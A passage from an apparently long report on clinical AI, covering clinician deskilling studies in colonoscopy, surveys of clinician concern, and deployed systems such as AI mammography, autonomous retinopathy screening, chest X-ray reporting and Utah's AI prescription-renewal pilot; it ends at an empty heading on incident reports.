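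This gap matters most where a human supervises and has to take over. In all six experiments, the task made participants take in the case by opening an image, watching a video or examining a patient. The intensive-care doctors also had to choose a dose before they saw the AI's, so their 83% success rate comes from people who had just built up their own understanding of the case. At Level 3 on the 2021 scale by Festor and colleagues, there may be some delay before a human responds to the system's call for help. The doctor who responds may then have to build up that understanding while the patient deteriorates.

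Researchers could test this in an anaesthesia simulator with the earlier example of the bleeding patient. One group of anaesthetists could adjust the blood-pressure drug by hand while another supervised the automatic pump. After 40 minutes, the researchers would hide the screens and ask how the dose had changed, why, and what would happen when the pump reached its maximum. They would then restart the simulation, disconnect the pressure sensor and time the takeover.

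If supervisors looked at the rising dose but couldn't explain it, the problem would be a lack of understanding. If they explained it correctly but still took over slowly, a better dose display would probably not help, and the researchers would have to consider whether the supervisors lacked practice or had misplaced trust in the pump.

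## Studies and surveys of skill loss

An anaesthetist who is slow to take over from an automatic pump may be out of practice. Nearly all the direct evidence on skill loss comes from studies of colonoscopy with the AI off, and it conflicts. Researchers in Poland found that unaided performance fell, but researchers in Norway and Japan found no decline.

Skill loss has to be measured with the AI off, because a score with the AI on combines the clinician's skill with the software's. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of nodules by herself, the software marks 90%, and the two miss nodules independently. Together they find 98%. If her own rate drops to 70%, they still find 97%, and a hospital that tracks only assisted results would probably not notice. During an outage, she would miss 30 nodules in 100 instead of 20.

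### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening, so the equipment turned the software on for some days and off for others, and the endoscopists still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it.

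Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is a good measure because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

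| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The patients differed between the two periods, so Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. They also allowed for differences between endoscopists. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The unadjusted ratio was 0.70, so the measured differences between patients explain almost none of the fall.

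The fall may not have involved the most dangerous growths. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. These larger or more abnormal adenomas are the most likely to become cancer. Endoscopists also found six cancers before the software was introduced and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful change, but they suggest that most of the missed growths were small or less abnormal.

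### Did the software cause the fall?

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without AI, so other changes that winter could have lowered detection. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later figure excludes the first 100 at each centre.

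In the newspaper article *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth suggests that endoscopists with twice as many procedures may have paid less attention to each one. This is possible, but Budzyń and colleagues counted only diagnostic procedures. If these replaced screening procedures, the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less. The study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to settle the matter.

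Patients from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But that group was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients in the earlier group and 40% in the later one. The adjustment only separated patients with alarm symptoms from everyone else, so it could easily have missed a change in why doctors referred patients.

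The best evidence, though ambiguous, comes from the colonoscopies done with the software on. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If only unaided skill had declined in Poland, detection with the software on should have been near or above the original 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. This suggests that something lowered detection whether or not the software was running. The patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the software may have caused a general loss of vigilance that its boxes only partly offset. Chance may also explain some of the difference between 28.4% and 25.3%, which was not statistically significant after adjustment.

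The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why some groups fell further than others, but not why the average fell, because nobody chose the centres for their high starting rates.

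Even if the software did cause the fall, "skill loss" may be the wrong name for it. Skills decay through disuse, and these endoscopists kept practising without AI throughout. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months of part-time use. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinicians who come to rely on such tools become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without them. If so, the fall would be closer to complacency that persists after the software is off. A hospital's refresher training may do little for someone who still has the skill but searches less carefully.

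Romańczyk called the result a surprise and named over-reliance as part of the likely cause, according to Fortune (2025). A comment the journal published alongside the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, as quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025). The researchers were more cautious in their later reply to letters about the study, describing it as hypothesis-generating and saying that clinical studies are now needed to determine whether the effect is genuine. They have offered to share the data under certain conditions, but nobody appears to have published a reanalysis.

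### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

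| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before, allowing for differences between endoscopists (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group got significantly better or worse at working unaided. Three of the experienced endoscopists improved and three declined, as one would expect from chance. But the results are also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced group, which would be nearly as large as the loss in the Polish study.

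Pedersen and colleagues explain the conflicting results by timing. The Polish endoscopists did their unaided colonoscopies while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore disappear once clinicians stop using AI. That would be better news for a hospital retiring an AI product than for one with an outage, when clinicians must immediately work without AI. The Norwegian researchers averaged results over a phase that lasted months, which could have hidden poor performance in the first week.

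The results may also differ because the studies measured different outcomes. In Poland, the fall in detection seems to have been mainly in less serious adenomas. If many of those were under 5 mm, the Norwegian measure would have missed a similar fall. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. At one Japanese centre, half the endoscopy rooms had AI from 2021 to 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They also kept a running total of successes and failures to see whether an endoscopist was drifting above or below an expected rate. In unaided procedures, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least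 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

In Japan, as in Poland, the unaided colonoscopies took place over the same months as the AI-assisted ones, so the explanation based on timing doesn't account for the Japanese result. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may improve naturally over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls it "the first robust evidence" against deskilling, but acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the endoscopists were not beginners. The editorial wrongly describes the Polish finding as strongest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.

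The Polish study is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance, but it does not prove that AI reduces it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes research on deskilling in colonoscopy as inconsistent. A stronger test would randomise whole centres to receive AI or not, then compare their unaided detection over the same months.

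### Detection while the AI is on

A hospital also has to weigh any loss of unaided skill against the benefit of using the AI. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* cites a meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials with over 18,000 patients, in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.0% of patients when they used AI and 35.9% when they did not. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it in a Danish trial of 795 patients.

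Other trials found little or no benefit. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomised trial in which AI did not significantly raise experienced endoscopists' detection rate. An abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports detection rates of 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without it among 1,373 participants. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths.

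Budzyń and colleagues argue that their finding casts doubt on the favourable trials. If endoscopists become less careful without AI because they use it on other days, detection in the unaided arm of a trial will be lower than it was in ordinary practice before AI. In their data, comparing only colonoscopies done after AI was introduced would suggest that the software raised detection by 2.9 points (25.3% against 22.4%), but assisted detection was 3.1 points below the level before AI. The argument depends on the fall in unaided detection being real and caused by the software, and it is unclear how many trials it would affect.

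If both effects are real, the balance depends on how often clinicians have to work without AI. Let *g* be the gain in detection with AI on, *d* the loss with it off, and *u* the share of procedures done without it. The average change from the time before AI is:

*g*(1 − *u*) − *d* × *u*

With the pooled gain of 8.1 points and the Polish loss of 6.0, patients as a whole benefit as long as fewer than about 57% of procedures are unaided. A few days of outage a year would hardly affect the average, although patients examined on those days would be worse off than patients were before the hospital bought the software. But the calculation assumes that the trials measured the gain accurately. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about the control groups, the true *g* is smaller and could be negative, as it is in their own data.

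### Trainees

A test for never-skilling has to compare trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it, both with the AI off.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. The study covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided afterwards. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see (12.5% against 7.1%), and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained endoscopists to look more thoroughly.

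This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the study effectively compared six trainees rather than 6,000 patients. It was retrospective and did not randomise the trainees. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates range from 14% to 36%. If individual rates typically vary by about five points around the average, two groups of three would often differ by four or more points even if training had no effect. The published confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points greatly understates the uncertainty because it treats each patient as separate evidence.

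The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway did better only while the AI was on. After its removal, they were not significantly better than at the start, after adjusting for differences between endoscopists. This suggests neither faster learning nor never-skilling, but the result is hard to interpret because they had gained more than a year of experience by then. They might have improved more over that year without AI, or they may already have plateaued, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped rising after 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

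*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* is a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped these endoscopists find more adenomas while they were using it. The trials did not establish how well endoscopists perform without AI after training, which the meta-analysis identifies as the priority question for future research.

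A randomised trial outside medicine found something closer to never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the group with AI scored 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors, a skill clinicians also need to supervise AI.

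Trainees may learn differently from the two kinds of tool. A box around a polyp appears while the trainee is looking at the bowel, so it can show her what she has overlooked, whereas a coding assistant can do the work before the learner has attempted it. If this difference matters, software that drafts a complete diagnosis could pose a greater risk to trainees' skills than software that marks an image. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring how well doctors diagnose unaided after training with a language model.

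### Surveys and interviews

In a US survey, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI (Wolters Kluwer, *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, 2026). Lenharo reported these figures in *Nature* in June 2026. The research firm Ipsos conducted the survey from 11 to 14 March 2026, recruiting 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients from online panels (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software, so it has a commercial interest in how hospitals adopt AI.

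Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns* (2026) gives a figure of 74% for clinicians. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* shows that this figure combines the results for the same doctors and nurses, so it is not confirmation from a second survey. With samples of this size, the seven-point difference between doctors and nurses could easily be chance. Wolters Kluwer also reports that 68% of patients were concerned.

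Other surveys produced quite different numbers. The figures in EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* appear to come from the American Medical Association's 2026 survey of physicians. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports a much lower figure from another clinician survey.

| Reported by | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
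| Wolters Kluwer | 355 doctors and nurses | Concern about "deskilling" due to over-reliance on AI | 74% |
| EMARKETER | Doctors | At least mild apprehension about skill loss | 88% |
| EMARKETER | Doctors | "Very" or "somewhat" concerned about skill loss among students and residents | 70% |
| Diagnostic Imaging | Clinicians | Concern about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills | 39% |

Much of the variation probably comes from how the questions were worded. Counting even mild apprehension raises the number, and people who choose their concerns from a list may report fewer than people who rate each one. Wolters Kluwer's definition of deskilling, as reported by Fierce Healthcare, also combines over-reliance on AI with a reduced ability to spot its mistakes. A doctor who worries about automation bias but not about losing skills could therefore still count among the 74%.

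For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors at two German hospitals in the summer of 2024. All had used an AI tool that helps choose antibiotics for sepsis, in a project funded by the German health ministry. Some expected AI to lead to deskilling or automation bias, and one imagined that people might stop reasoning for themselves about the right treatment. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy. The interviews lasted 14 to 34 minutes and were mainly meant to test questions for later research, so they can illustrate doctors' opinions but not show how common those opinions are.

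None of these results measures skill loss, because doctors may worry about losing skills they still have, or may not notice a decline. Rosenbluth reports that Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that individual doctors would notice a change in their own ability.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an endoscopist does 100 colonoscopies before AI is introduced and 100 unaided ones after, and her true detection rate stays at 28%. Her measured rate would still fall by six points or more about one time in six, by chance alone. She would need roughly 800 procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A department could pool its endoscopists' results, or test each of them on a fixed set of recordings to remove the differences between patients.

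### Do lost skills matter?

Wachter questioned whether the Polish finding matters. He told Rosenbluth that new technologies have often made old skills obsolete without harm. Doctors in the 18th century examined a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope. Many doctors today would struggle to do this, and nobody suggests that they should practise it.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that he used to worry that colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

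The example supports both sides. The old skill became less necessary because surgeons found another way to handle the complications, not simply because the new method was better in routine cases. Until then, a patient with a serious complication still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. Wachter raises a similar concern about the present. Even if AI tools were perfect, not every health system has them, so a doctor used to AI may move to a hospital that expects her to work without it.

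Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, replies that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as conditions change. He told Rosenbluth that even new ceiling lights can make its output completely wrong. He asks how doctors will catch the errors if they lose the relevant skills.

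Ahmad's reply is persuasive for software whose mistakes look like its correct answers. A doctor can tell when a stethoscope is broken and borrow another, but gets no sign when software misses a flat polyp. The reply still doesn't show that every clinician must keep every skill, since someone other than the user can check the software.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, take a middle position. They prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably points out polyps, an endoscopist may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills that people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

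### The skills a fallback role requires

These three conditions call for different skills, and an automatic device that hands control to a clinician partway through a task adds another.

| Situation | What the clinician has to do | Skill she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The software is unavailable | Do the whole task at the usual volume | Unaided accuracy and speed |
| The software has become less accurate | Notice the change and decide whether to stop using it | Knowledge of what normal results look like, and authority to act |
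| The software gives one wrong answer | Reject it | Her own reading of that case |
| The device hands over during treatment | Take control before the patient comes to harm | An understanding of the patient's state, and practice at manual control |

A clinician might pass a test of one of these skills and fail a test of another. A radiologist could read 50 X-rays accurately in a quiet room but be too slow to cover an emergency department when the software stops working. An anaesthetist could spot a wrong dose on a screen but be clumsy at adjusting the pump by hand. As Bainbridge argued about industrial operators, people who take over only when something has gone wrong may need more skill than those who do the job every day.

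The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese researchers measured unaided accuracy in routine work, which is most relevant to the first row. An endoscopist who has become worse at detecting polyps is probably also worse at noticing those the software misses, but none of these researchers tested that separately. They also did not test whether endoscopists could tell that the software had become less accurate.

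A hospital can let a skill lapse if none of these situations requires it, or if somebody else can supply it in time. A general practice that uses the retinopathy screener doesn't need doctors who can read retinal photographs if an eye clinic can read them during an outage. A hospital that files normal chest X-rays automatically could rely on a regional reporting service, but only if the service has enough radiologists who still read such images themselves. If every hospital in the region uses the same software, they could all need those radiologists at once during an outage.

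## Clinical systems in use: results and incident reports

Results from systems in use depend on the software, the people who check it and what happens to the patient afterwards. Four systems cover much of the range of autonomy. One is an AI mammography tool used by radiologists, who read every image. An eye-screening system and an X-ray reporting system can issue some results on their own, and a prescription service in Utah is meant to operate with less physician review over time.

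### Mammography with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned women to either this arrangement or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The software was Transpara, a commercial product with FDA clearance and the CE mark that devices need for sale in Europe.

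A radiologist still saw every image, so the arrangement fits Level 2 on the Health Sector Coordinating Council's scale. But the software determined on its own which women would have no second reader.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post, and the other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

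| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The MASAI trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by 20% or more. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction, which the trial did not establish. The same article reports that in earlier MASAI results, radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, with no rise in false positives.

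The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously. The published rates imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, but the difference in interval cancers was much smaller, with about 82 with AI and 93 without it. Some of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have been found more than two years later, and some might never have caused symptoms. Chance could also explain part of the mismatch between the extra cancers found and the smaller reduction in interval cancers. Longer follow-up would help to separate these explanations.

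MASAI is good evidence that this combination of software and radiologists works about as well as two radiologists, with much less labour, but it is weaker evidence about automation bias. In the reader experiment described earlier, sensitivity fell to 39% on cancers the AI had missed. A similar drop could occur in a screening programme with little effect on the overall figures if the AI misses few cancers. To measure that drop, researchers would have to look separately at women whose cancers the software had rated low risk.

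AJMC (2026) notes that results could differ with less experienced radiologists, and that the trial covered one screening round in one country. One round cannot show whether radiologists will still read as carefully after ten years with the software. The trial is complete, and its investigators conclude that health services may consider using AI-supported screening.

### Retinopathy screening without a reader

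The retinopathy screener IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, gives its result without any clinician looking at the photographs. For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. The software correctly identified about 87% of the people with more than mild retinopathy and about 90% of those without it. It produced a result for about 96% of participants. The FDA authorised it in April 2018.

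Suppose a practice screens 1,000 patients and 100 of them have more than mild disease. The software would miss about 13 of those 100 and unnecessarily refer about 90 of the other 900. The best protection for the 13 would be attending their next screening appointment.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21, younger than the adults for whom the FDA had first authorised the screener. Everyone offered the AI examination at the diabetes clinic completed it, whereas only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination. This is a very large gain in access, but much still depends on what happens after a positive result. Of the 25 young people with a positive AI result, only 16 went on to see a specialist. The other nine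 had no eye care, although the software had completed its task.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, an X-ray software product, received a CE mark in 2022 for reporting X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence. It passes the rest to radiologists. Its maker tests it on each hospital's old images before letting it report alone there.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues estimated the effect of having AI report chest X-rays autonomously. They ran the software on existing X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, and experts judged which images were normal.

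| Experts' judgement | X-rays | Classed as normal by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 429 | 120 |
| Abnormal | 1,100 | 10 |

The software sent 99.1% of the abnormal images to a radiologist by clearing images cautiously. It cleared only 28% of the normal images, or about 8% of all images, so a hospital would save far less work than the phrase "autonomous reporting" suggests.

A hospital should also know how many of the images reported by software alone are abnormal, which it can't work out from the share of abnormal images sent to a radiologist. The software would have filed 130 reports alone, and experts considered ten of those images (8%) abnormal. The researchers classed the abnormality as critical in only one of the ten. The radiologists' original reports had missed many more abnormalities, so letting software file these reports need not be worse than current practice. However,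 every patient in the study already had a radiologist's report, so the study cannot show what would have happened to the ten if nobody had looked at their images.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American telehealth company, signed an agreement with the state of Utah in October 2025 that lets its AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the request fits clinical guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it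 passes the case to a physician.

The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The 192 drugs on the original list still vary widely in risk, from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

The agreement reduces physician review in stages. The levels in the last column depend on whether a human acts before or after the consequences begin, following the council's reasoning.

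| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Council level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 2 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 3 |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | 4 |

The same software would therefore move through three levels without a change to its code. Other accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean many more reviews. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in phase 2. If that is right, patients in phase 2 will have much less protection than the agreement provides for.

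#### Legal status and the medical board's objection

*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. The pilot therefore runs with one state's permission, without the kind of premarket review the retinopathy screener went through.

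Each renewal still names a human prescriber. Utah agreed not to take action against prescribers for relying on the AI, as long as their only role is to be named and they do not deal with the patient directly. Patients can still sue the company.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was reviewing every refill in phase 1. That was a fair answer for phase 1, but the later phases remove this review.

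#### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

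For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and neither physician agreed with about two of those. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations, or about nine per 100 requests, overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals.

These figures are encouraging but probably too favourable. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The 97% also depends on a rule that favours approval, since a second physician could approve a renewal that the first had questioned. If two physicians had reviewed every renewal, each had independently objected to 9%, and either could block a renewal, only about 83% would have passed. Real physicians would tend to object to the same renewals, so the true figure under that rule would be higher.

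The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention her kidney disease, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists changes to the pilot, including an independent evaluation and better requirements for records and continuity of care.

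The slides also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible because some renewals have no single right answer. But high agreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate unless some physicians judge the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase 1 were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%. More importantly, a physician checked each of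 those patients' renewals first, so the results provide little evidence about the safety of renewals without that check.

Doctronic's proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Company founders were among the researchers. Deciding how to treat a new complaint also differs from deciding whether to keep a patient on a drug for another 90 days.

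#### Current standing

Seven months after launch, Utah's pilot was still in phase 1. The state has since kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). No results for unreviewed renewals have appeared, so the autonomous part of the pilot is still only planned.

Utah has nevertheless gone further with other companies. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering prescriptions for eight topical acne medicines. Its AI chooses the treatment, which Doctronic's may not do. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. After that, a physician will check at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee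 the reviews.

Utah also approved August AI, which will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that clinicians will review the output of both at first. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce that review. This is a better safeguard than reducing review after a fixed number of patients, because regulators can look at the results before they decide.

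Few clinicians seem ready for AI to prescribe autonomously. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers. Of these, 23.5% supported autonomous refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and no more than about 5% supported autonomous new prescriptions, even for low-risk drugs. The researchers recruited through email lists, so the exact percentages may not hold for prescribers in general.

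### What remains when no clinician reviews the case

Automation bias at the point of decision requires a person who can defer to the software. If no clinician looks at the retinal photographs, the software's output cannot lead one to abandon a correct reading. All of the software's errors then reach the patient, but so do correct answers that a clinician might have wrongly overridden.

People still have to do much of the surrounding work.

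| System | Clinician before the result takes effect | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-supported mammography | One or two radiologists | Deciding whom to recall, and diagnosing them |
| Retinopathy screener | None | Taking usable photographs, and getting patients with positive results to a specialist |
| Normal X-ray reporting | None for the images it clears | Reading all other images, and auditing the cleared ones |
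| Utah renewals in phase 3 | None unless the AI or the patient asks for one | Handling escalations, dispensing the drug, and checking the monthly sample |

Over-reliance can reappear in this surrounding work. A general practitioner may dismiss a patient's blurred vision because the screener gave a negative result last month. In Utah, the pharmacy receives a note that an AI issued the renewal, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. But a pharmacist who has dispensed hundreds of these renewals without trouble may stop checking them closely.

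Fallback also requires people who can do the work. If Doctronic's service stopped, patients would have to return to their own prescribers, and prescribers are in short supply in rural Utah. A patient with two days of heart medicine left would need a prescriber quickly.

Sampling makes monitoring cheaper but slow to detect rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and one in 500 is unsafe. If physicians review 5% of renewals, each month's sample has about a 10% chance of including an unsafe one. If they review 10%, the chance is about 18%. Even at the higher rate, it would take five or six months on average for an unsafe renewal to appear in a sample, and a patient could finish a 90-day supply in that time. The reviewer would also have to recognise that the renewal was unsafe.

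#### Is full autonomy only theoretical?

The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls Level 5 theoretical in clinical care. PHTI, whose scale covers prescribing, calls its top level hypothetical and says no FDA-cleared product operates without oversight.

These claims are true if full autonomy means that a system works in any medical setting, or that no human has any part in running it. The retinopathy screener handles one disease, and staff must operate it. ChestLink clears a small share of one kind of image. Even the last phase of the Utah pilot keeps escalation and monthly review.

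But the claims don't mean that a clinician always checks the result. The retinopathy screener, which the FDA authorised in 2018, performs its narrow task autonomously, and patients with negative results can go home without anyone having examined their photographs. Nolla's pilot also comes close to PHTI's top level for one group of medicines, since after the first 100 patients its AI can start a treatment that no physician has reviewed. It is therefore more useful for a hospital to ask which decisions take effect before a clinician sees them than to ask whether full autonomy exists.

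### What incident reports contain

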